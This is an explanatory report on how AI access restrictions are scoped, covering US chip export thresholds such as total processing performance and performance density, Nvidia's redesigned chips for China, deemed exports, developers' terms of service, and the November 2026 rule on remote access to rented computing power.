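# Specifying which compute, accounts and model access an AI restriction covers

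## What does a restriction have to specify?

A restriction on access to AI is a rule, an order or a contract term that keeps some people from getting or using chips, rented computing power, trained models or the services built on them. Governments impose such restrictions to keep capable systems away from foreign militaries or criminals. Companies impose them too, mostly on customers they do not trust and competitors who might copy their models. Someone has to settle each restriction's scope, which is the items, people, places and uses it covers. For example, if a minister promises "no advanced AI for hostile states", a cloud company's compliance staff have to decide whether a customer with a Singapore address and a Chinese shareholder may log in.

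### From the chip to the tool

Many suppliers stand between a chip factory and a person typing a question. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Other firms build the chips into servers. A data-centre operator houses, powers and connects the servers, and a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure rents out their computing power, or compute. A developer uses compute to train a model, which produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves and sell hosted access, which means the model stays on the provider's servers and customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). Each customer has an account, which one person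 or a thousand may use. The model may also call tools to do things such as run code, browse the web or use a connected service.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace supply ties among about 9,700 organisations. They prefer to call the result a network because one company often has several roles. A cloud provider, for example, may also train models and sell applications. They call an organisation upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and what it does affects everyone downstream. Cutting access far upstream therefore has a broad effect, which is both its appeal and its drawback. Blocking a chip shipment stops every later use of those chips, including harmless ones, while closing an account stops only one customer, who may open another. Public documents omit private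 deals, so a regulator using the map to look for chokepoints would miss a resale contract that nobody announced.

Different parties can cut off access at different points. An exporter can refuse to ship a chip but usually cannot turn it off once the buyer has it. A data-centre operator can disconnect machines, and a cloud provider can end a rental. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drawing on earlier research, describes how cloud providers could secure equipment, record who rented what, verify customers and enforce restrictions by shutting customers out. It also gives the usual reasons for treating compute as a point of control: outsiders can detect it, its owners can exclude others from it, inspectors can count it, and a handful of firms make the chips.

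*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) contrasts open models, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, which anyone can obtain, with proprietary models behind restricted APIs. A developer can decline to release a model's weights, but it cannot recall them once they are published. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that nobody can in practice contain their spread. The provider of a hosted model, by contrast, can shut off access for one customer or for all of them.

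The provider can suspend an account, and the organisation that holds the account can remove a single user. The provider may not know that the user exists. The *Commercial Terms of Service* that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, offers to businesses make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and allow the customer to build products for its own users.

When a model uses tools, the chain of access extends beyond the account. OpenAI's *Service Terms* let the company remove a GPT (a version of ChatGPT customised by a user) at any time without notice, and they apply OpenAI's developer rules to the outside services that a GPT calls, while Anthropic's terms disclaim responsibility for third-party features. The operator of an outside service can also refuse the model's calls. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable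 5* warns that a company may pass on access to an export-controlled model if its internal tools or autonomous agents automatically forward foreign employees' requests.

### Licences, exports and terms of service

Most government restrictions in this field are export controls, and the American ones matter most because so many of the chips and models come from American firms. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. It mainly does this by requiring exporters to get a government licence before a transfer.

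How close a licence requirement comes to a ban depends on how officials treat applications. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that, under the US chip rules of October 2023, BIS presumed it would deny licences for China and other destinations under a US arms embargo. Exporters to the other countries covered, such as Saudi Arabia, faced the same licence requirement, but BIS presumed approval unless the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) had its headquarters in an embargoed place.

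In US law, "export" covers more than sending something abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) includes any shipment or transmission out of the United States, and also the "deemed export", which is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. The release counts as an export to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, mentions oral briefings, demonstrations and site visits as ways this can happen, so an engineer in Texas can export a controlled design to India by explaining it to a colleague whose most recent citizenship is Indian. The deemed-export definition covers source code, the program as people write it, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule doesn't apply to releases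 to US citizens, permanent residents and certain "protected individuals".

All of this assumes that the recipient receives the controlled item. Someone who queries a hosted model receives answers but not the weights. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, therefore thinks it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. US controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law plainly covered it.

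A company's terms of service can look like an export rule but have different legal force. Anyone who violates the export regulations, or an order or licence under them, faces BIS sanctions, whereas a customer who breaks Anthropic's terms faces suspension or termination, and any dispute goes to arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin. Terms bind only the parties to the contract, but the company can make them stricter than the law requires and change them quickly. Anthropic's amendments take effect 30 days after it posts them, or immediately when the law has changed. Its contract also forbids customers to give access to any person, country or use that US law prohibits, so a new government order becomes a contractual duty for every customer without a change to the contract's text.

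### Six dimensions of scope

A restriction, whether written by a ministry or a company, has to specify the item, person, place, use, quantity and duration it covers. Most of these are familiar from export controls, where BIS tells exporters to establish, among other facts, what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The item may be a class of chip, a set of weights or one named model. The person may be a named company, everyone of a certain nationality, or every firm with a certain kind of owner. Place is harder to specify because the user, the server and the customer's registered office can be in three different countries, and a rule has to pick one or more of them. Specifying the use distinguishes, for example, fixing software from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A quantity threshold exempts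 small cases. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips applies only above 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. Duration covers the start, the end and any condition for release. Under Anthropic's terms, a suspension is to end as soon as reasonably possible after the customer fixes the cause, whereas a termination has no such condition for release.

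If a drafter leaves one of the six dimensions blank, the restriction is unlimited in that respect. If the text names no place, the restriction applies everywhere, and if it gives no quantity, it applies even to a single query. One dimension can also change without the others. Reddie reports that when the US Commerce Department eased a June 2026 order against two Anthropic models, it released one of them to a list of named entities and their foreign employees. This changed who could have the model but not its status as a controlled item.

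### One engineer under four rules

Suppose a Singaporean citizen who was born in China works in Singapore as an engineer for a local subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company. The subsidiary has no contract with any American AI developer. It pays a reseller, and the engineer's requests reach a US model through the reseller's account. The engineer uses the model to fix bugs in shipping software.

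Actual restrictions conflict on whether this engineer is covered. OpenAI's *Supported Countries and Territories* lists places, including Singapore. The June 2026 order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to train competing models, which the engineer is not doing.

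| Basis of the rule | Example | The engineer is | The answer would change if the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | OpenAI's country list | allowed | worked from mainland China |
| Nationality | US order of June 2026 | barred | were a US citizen |
| Ownership | Anthropic's 50% rule | barred | joined a firm without such an owner |
| Use | Anthropic's ban on training competing models | allowed | collected the model's answers to train a rival |

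OpenAI and Google have confirmed that they supply Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, which reports on a *Financial Times* investigation of July 2026. The sales were legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that nationality alone should not decide access. A month earlier, it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation, so its rule on use blocked people whom its rule on location had allowed.

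When access is sold through a reseller, a restriction also has to specify whose rule applies. Anthropic forbids resale without its approval, and its ownership rule extends to customers who reach its models through cloud services, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. For OpenAI's models, the rule can depend on the seller. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance*, citing The Information, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI keeps most Chinese firms from using its AI, while Microsoft has the right to sell the same technology and does not impose the same limits. The Singapore sales seem slightly at odds with this, but OpenAI may treat overseas subsidiaries differently. ByteDance, the Beijing-based owner of TikTok, was on track to spend over $1 billion a year on Microsoft's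 AI and cloud services, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026).

Even "nationality" needs a definition. If the engineer visits California and a colleague there shares controlled source code, the BIS regulations treat that as an export to Singapore, the country of the engineer's most recent citizenship. According to Boston College's guide, the separate US regulations for military items count every citizenship a person holds or has ever held, so the same conversation would also be an export to China under those rules.

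### Too wide and too narrow

A restriction is over-inclusive when it covers cases it was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant for. Both errors arise because rule-makers can seldom observe the danger itself. A government may fear that a customer will hand a model's abilities to a foreign army, but it can only check an address, a passport or a share register, which only roughly track that danger.

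Changing a restriction so that it misses fewer targets tends to make it block more harmless companies, and vice versa. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 companies rent a model and the government wants to stop 40 of them. A rule against companies more than 50% owned from a certain country blocks 100 companies, including 30 targets, so 70 harmless companies lose access and 10 targets keep it. Lowering the threshold to 25% blocks 200 companies, including 38 targets, so only 2 targets keep access but 162 harmless companies lose it. Moving the ownership threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. If investigators instead find out who appoints each company's directors, the government might block 60 companies, including 37 targets, so 23 harmless companies lose access and 3 targets keep it. Both errors are then smaller than under the 50% rule because the government has better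 information about each company.

A poorly chosen measure can restrict people it shouldn't and miss people it should cover. For example, a nationality rule shuts out a Singaporean engineer who fixes shipping software but admits an American colleague who is collecting answers to train the parent company's own model. Covering too many people can even defeat a restriction's purpose. Rozenshtein notes that a control on Anthropic's weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign staff, including some of the researchers it would need to fix the faults that alarmed the government.

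Better information is hard to get and to use in time, for three recurring reasons. It is often hard to identify who controls a resource, because the customer named in the contract, the owner behind that customer and the person using the resource may all be different. Hardware and software need different treatment, because someone has to ship and house a chip, while anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them. Acting quickly also makes it harder to be precise. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality on the evening the June order arrived, so it switched the two models off for everyone.

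## How are restricted chips defined?

US export rules define an advanced AI chip mainly by how much arithmetic it can do, and they contain no list of banned products. A seller calculates two numbers from the chip's datasheet and compares them with the thresholds in 3A090, the entry for AI chips in the Commerce Control List, which is BIS's catalogue of goods that may need a licence.

### Total processing performance

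The first number is total processing performance (TPP), for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These operations make up most of the work in training or running a neural network. Manufacturers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. A seller can therefore calculate TPP by multiplying the advertised operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each input. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

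Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's total processing performance (TPP) roughly the same across number formats, because a chip usually runs about half as fast when the numbers are twice as long. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts. The seller must also use the theoretical peak speed and add up every processing unit on the chip, so dividing the chip internally doesn't lower its score.

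Some chips can skip zeros in the data, and their makers advertise the faster "sparse" speed this allows. The rule uses the slower "dense" speed, which helps manufacturers by giving their chips a lower TPP. Nvidia advertises nearly 4,000 trillion sparse 8-bit operations per second for the H100, and using that figure by mistake would double the chip's TPP.

### Performance density and the thresholds

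The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuits) in square millimetres. Only logic dies with three-dimensional transistors count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4.

Category 3A090 has two main parts. A chip falls into one of them if it meets either of that part's tests, which stood as follows in the January 2025 text:

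| Test | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, first | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a, second | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, first | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

3A090.a covers the chips BIS most wants to control. 3A090.b covers weaker chips, and an exporter can ship the data-centre models among them without an ordinary licence if it meets certain conditions. A chip with a TPP under 4,800 falls outside both parts if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres. This exempts most gaming hardware, but it also means that whether a chip is restricted depends partly on how its maker markets it.

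A controlled chip is still restricted when it is built into a server, because the companion category 4A090.a covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips at or above the 3A090.a limits (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025).

### Chips made to fit the thresholds

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, had a different second test. It covered a chip only if the chip scored at least 4,800 on an earlier form of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then its main data-centre chip, scored 4,992 and had a link that ran at exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the link slowed to 400. It did the same with the H100, whose link ran at 900, and called the result the H800.

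The H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832. Its slower link was supposed to hinder training, because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and chips that wait for data waste their computing power. But engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work differently. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. BIS had already changed the test in October 2023, after learning that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones.

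The 2023 rule dropped the link speed test and added one for performance density. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS wanted to stop buyers from combining a larger number of smaller chips. The density test makes that substitution expensive. To match the H100's total processing performance of 15,832 with chips just under a density of 3.2, a buyer needs about 4,950 square millimetres of advanced silicon, six times the H100's own area.

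Nvidia then designed the H20, which has the same die as the H100 with most of its arithmetic capacity removed. The H20 performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. It meets neither 3A090.a test. It also falls outside 3A090.b, which was meant to cover near misses, because its TPP is 32 points (1.3%) too low for the first test and its density is about 0.3 too low for the second.

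Nvidia similarly replaced its RTX 4090 gaming card in China with the RTX 4090D. The 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, above the 4,800 limit that applies even to consumer products, while the 4090D has a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090D's density is well above 5.92, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centres.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, as did any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The 3A090 tests, which the H20 had passed, covered neither property. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. That summer the government agreed to grant licences after all, and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it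 will stop selling some AI data center chips*. By then Beijing was reportedly steering state bodies away from Nvidia's products. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts H20 sales at only about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported that autumn.

### The January 2026 rule

In January 2026, a BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for some chips above the thresholds. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.

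The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have chosen this rule's thresholds to fit existing chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia designed chips to fit BIS's thresholds. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule came five weeks after President Trump announced that Nvidia's H200 could go to approved Chinese customers. The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. National Law Review (2026) calculates a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832 for the H200, the same as the H100's, and 20,919 for the MI325X, just under the rule's ceiling of 21,000. Nvidia's newer B200, at 36,000, is far above it.

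Meeting the ceilings only earns an application a hearing. The exporter must also certify that:

- US customers will not wait longer for their chips as a result, and the order will not divert factory capacity from chips meant for them;
- the total TPP shipped to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what US customers have received of the same product;
- the chips are not for military or weapons uses, and no barred party will get remote access to them;
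- the buyer has described its customer checks and physical security, and the exporter has given BIS a list of remote users connected to China or seven other places;
- an independent laboratory, headquartered in the United States, will test samples from every shipment on US soil.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. Shipments to China from a third country and sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China still face a presumption of denial.

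TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing condition means that chips bound for China have to enter the United States first. They incur a 25% tariff there, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule, which shows that officials can reuse a numerical definition for another purpose.

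Nvidia's sales to China have been modest. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, about 2% of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers every licensed Hopper product, so H200 sales may have been lower. Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission from Beijing, which was restricting imports to favour Chinese chipmakers. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The newer Blackwell chips had never been approved, and according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, the H200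 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best.

### What the numbers give and what they miss

With a numerical threshold, a seller can usually classify a chip in minutes from public figures, and two sellers should get the same answer. Export rules rarely allow such quick and consistent classification. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was so complex but still simplified the 3A090 calculation.

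A fixed number also goes out of date. The TPP threshold of 4,800 was just below the best data-centre chip of 2020. Nvidia's B300 now has a TPP of 54,000, more than eleven times the threshold, and even a gaming card already meets it. The US government had a similar problem with ordinary computers. It measured them with a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance for more than a decade before replacing it, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

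A bigger weakness is that TPP measures only arithmetic, while a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory. To produce each token (a word or word fragment) for a single user, a chip has to read all of the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, that is 70 gigabytes per token. The H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second and can produce at most about 57, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Still, the H20 was much better for running models than its TPP suggested.

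BIS has partly closed this gap. In December 2024 it added 3A090.c, which covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside AI processors. The limit is 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and Cleary Gottlieb report that, according to BIS, every such stack in production exceeded it. But 3A090.c excludes memory already packaged with a chip whose main function is processing, so it didn't restrict the H20. The January 2026 rule closed more of the gap by making memory bandwidth a second ceiling. It also counts memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't lower the figure by moving memory out of the package.

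Similarly, after BIS dropped link speed from the test in 2023, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second that it had withheld from the H800.

Buyers can also join many weaker chips together to match a stronger one. Seven H20s have a combined TPP of 16,576, which is higher than an H100's. The density test requires extra silicon only for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, because below that neither part of 3A090 applies at any density. Ten data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,590 each would match an H100 without extra silicon, though the buyer would have to connect all ten and keep them busy. A per-chip threshold can't really solve this. BIS's November 2026 rule on rented computing instead adds up the TPP of a whole data centre.

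### Notification duties and catch-all rules

BIS has added looser rules to catch chips that the thresholds miss. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a "gray zone" of chips that stay below the main limits but defeat the rule's purpose. One of these rules requires exporters to tell BIS about such chips in advance, and BIS may restrict them later. Under the procedure in Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), an exporter to China files a notice and waits 25 days for BIS to say whether it may go ahead. The duty applies to data-centre chips in 3A090.b and to consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. These limits are also numerical, so a designer can aim below them, as Nvidia did with the H20.

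Rules based on intended use are harder to design around than performance thresholds. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security has required a licence for certain items intended for a supercomputer in China, which it defines by the performance of the whole machine within a given volume. This rule can cover a large cluster of chips that are not individually controlled, but the seller has to know what the buyer is building. The government can also write directly to a company to require a licence, as it did for Nvidia's H20. This works for nearly any product, but it removes the certainty that made the thresholds attractive. Nvidia had correctly calculated that the H20 fell below the thresholds, and it still lost billions of dollars.

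### Chips that the manufacturer cannot measure

All of this assumes that the seller knows the chip's performance. Nvidia does, but a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and the file may not be enough to determine the chip's performance anyway. A dishonest customer can understate the performance, or order a modest die and have another firm combine several in one package. In 2024 TSMC suspended shipments to the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI processor.

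BIS at first gave foundries a warning sign: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. So in January 2025 it reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or an outside packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, it must presume that the chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption in three ways:

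1. A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as authorised under the rule, attests to a TPP and performance density below the limits.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed places, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no figure for 2028).

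Transistor count is a cruder measure of AI performance than TPP, but the foundry can check it. The foundry multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in a square millimetre. As an invented example, a 250-square-millimetre die at 100 million transistors per square millimetre counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion, which is over it, so designers can't evade the limit by combining modest dies. The limit also burdens designers of large processors unrelated to AI, who exceed it and have to show that they are trustworthy instead.

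Foundries had some trouble knowing whether the presumption still applied. BIS had stopped enforcing a related rule in May 2025, and as late as August 2026 the chairman of the Select Committee on China was asking BIS to make clear that the presumption remained in effect, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). The November 2026 rule settled the question by tightening the presumption. Designers can no longer rely on transistor counts if they or their ultimate parents are based in China or a range of other countries, according to National Law Review. A foundry also now needs a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this immediately affects designers headquartered in Israel, who cannot qualify as authorised and need individual approval from BIS.

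## How can a restriction reach computing power that is rented?

A company that cannot buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them. For example, a customer in Beijing can use chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, so no controlled item enters China. For years BIS held that its export regulations did not cover this. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS took this position on cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a company renting out computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

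The opinion became important once BIS restricted the chips in 2022. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips, partly because firms there built data centres to serve Chinese customers. Smuggling into China probably explains some of the imports. BIS at first only issued a warning, in May 2025. It told suppliers to be suspicious of data centres that train models for companies headquartered in China, because the models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A suspicious supplier had to investigate, but many companies believed that renting to a Chinese customer was still lawful in itself.

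The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap by controlling transfers of the chips. A supplier needs a licence to deliver them to a foreign data centre that rents enough computing power to certain customers. If the data centre takes on such customers later, BIS treats that as a new transfer of the chips.

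### The licence trigger

The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, applies to anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. They need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined total processing performance of the advanced chips in a group. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

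US controls often don't apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of it. BIS removed that exemption here, so the controls still apply when the chips are put into a foreign-made server. No licence exceptions apply. But BIS reviews applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries face for the same chips.

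National Law Review works out how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster at the threshold is small by AI developers' standards. Reaching it takes 95 servers of eight H100s each, which together draw about one megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS asked exporters to scrutinise data centres above ten megawatts. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train its V3 model add up to about 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the threshold.

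TPP measures speed, however, so the threshold limits how fast a customer can compute, not how much it computes in total. A developer with 757 H100s is below the threshold but could in principle do the same arithmetic as DeepSeek by running them 2.7 times as long, whereas a customer that rents 758 for an afternoon exceeds it.

BIS had earlier planned to limit chips by country. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left 18 close allies largely unrestricted and capped most other countries at 790 million TPP each (about 50,000 H100s) through 2027. Any one customer could receive 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce these quotas, and the November 2026 rule repealed them, along with a control on model weights.

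The new threshold and the old annual allowance count different things, although WilmerHale call the threshold notably low because it is less than half of the allowance. The Diffusion Rule counted chips delivered to a country, regardless of who used them, while section 744.24 counts only the computing power that reaches covered companies. A data centre in Japan can install 100,000 H100s without a licence as long as covered companies use fewer than 758 of them.

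The older rule was clearly more lenient about inference (running a finished model). Under its conditions, which CustomsMobile reproduces, approved data centres could rent out chips for inference unless the US government restricted data centres in the United States in the same way. The new threshold applies to both training and inference.

It is less clear whose access counts towards the total. BIS's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 400 H100s at the same site. The operator is over the threshold if BIS adds the two together, but well under it if BIS counts each customer separately.

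### Linked data centres

Suppose a single Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two sites. Each site provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, about half the threshold, but together they provide 12,665,600 TPP, which exceeds it. The operator needs a licence only if the sites are "linked data centers".

The definition that Legal 500 quotes counts sites as linked if networking infrastructure connects them "to share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", so a digital connection is enough. Without such a provision, an operator could avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* describes how developers are already spreading systems across campuses and even regions because a single site cannot supply enough electricity or cooling. Signals take longer to travel between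 distant sites, which makes the combined system less efficient, but engineers can work around some of the delay.

Ordinary cloud providers also share resources, balance workloads and replicate data across their whole networks. On a broad reading, 400 H100s in Tokyo and 400 in Frankfurt would count together even if the customer used one group to train a model and the other to run payroll. A narrow reading would count them together only if both sites worked on the same task. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the chips that serve covered companies separate from the rest, and suggests that the industry raise the issue in its comments to BIS.

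If the customer rents the 400 chips at each site from a different operator and connects the two sites itself, each operator may be unaware of the other's chips. The operators' suppliers would then probably lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement, and the customer could get its 800 H100s.

### Customers behind the customer

Section 744.24 covers access provided "to or for" a covered company, so it can apply even if the company does not log in itself. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble extends the requirement to a data centre whose customer trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to one, even if the customer is not itself covered. BIS would therefore treat a Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s to train a model for Alibaba much as it would treat Alibaba.

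The phrase "providing models" could have a much broader effect. If it includes selling access to a model, as OpenAI and Google do to Chinese groups' Singapore subsidiaries, and the model runs on enough chips in a foreign data centre, the supplier of those chips may need a licence. The rule about chips would then also partly restrict hosted models. If the phrase covers only handing over a trained model, the rule does not affect such sales.

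Chip sellers seldom know any of this, because they deal with the data centre, not its customers. BIS therefore expects the data centre to check its customers, and the seller to obtain enough information about those checks to show BIS that it did not know of a prohibited use. The data centre must ask, among other things, whether anyone in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

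If a data centre does not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The export regulations already count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but that normally requires some evidence. Here the lack of an answer is enough, whether the data centre refuses or is unable to answer, for instance because it has promised its customers confidentiality. BIS's 2025 presumption for foundries works in much the same way.

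The presumption gives data centres a strong reason to keep records, because those without records may find it hard to buy chips. It is less effective against lies, because a seller sees the data centre's paperwork, which may rest on what a customer's shell company wrote on a form. Sellers could therefore cut off an honest operator for poor records and keep supplying a dishonest one with good records.

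### Changes after delivery

An export licence normally covers a single shipment, but a data centre's customers can change every week. BIS deals with this by treating a switch to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence. Suppose a data centre in Japan receives 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese universities, and six months later a Chinese carmaker asks to rent 800 of them. The operator would need a licence before renting them to the carmaker, even though the chips have not moved. So would a later owner who had no part in the original import. WilmerHale note that foreign data centres run by American companies get no exception.

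Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that anyone who ships the chips without a licence must also warn the recipient that renting more than 12,000,000 TPP to covered companies will require one, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must obtain it. The recipient then cannot easily claim not to have known about the requirement.

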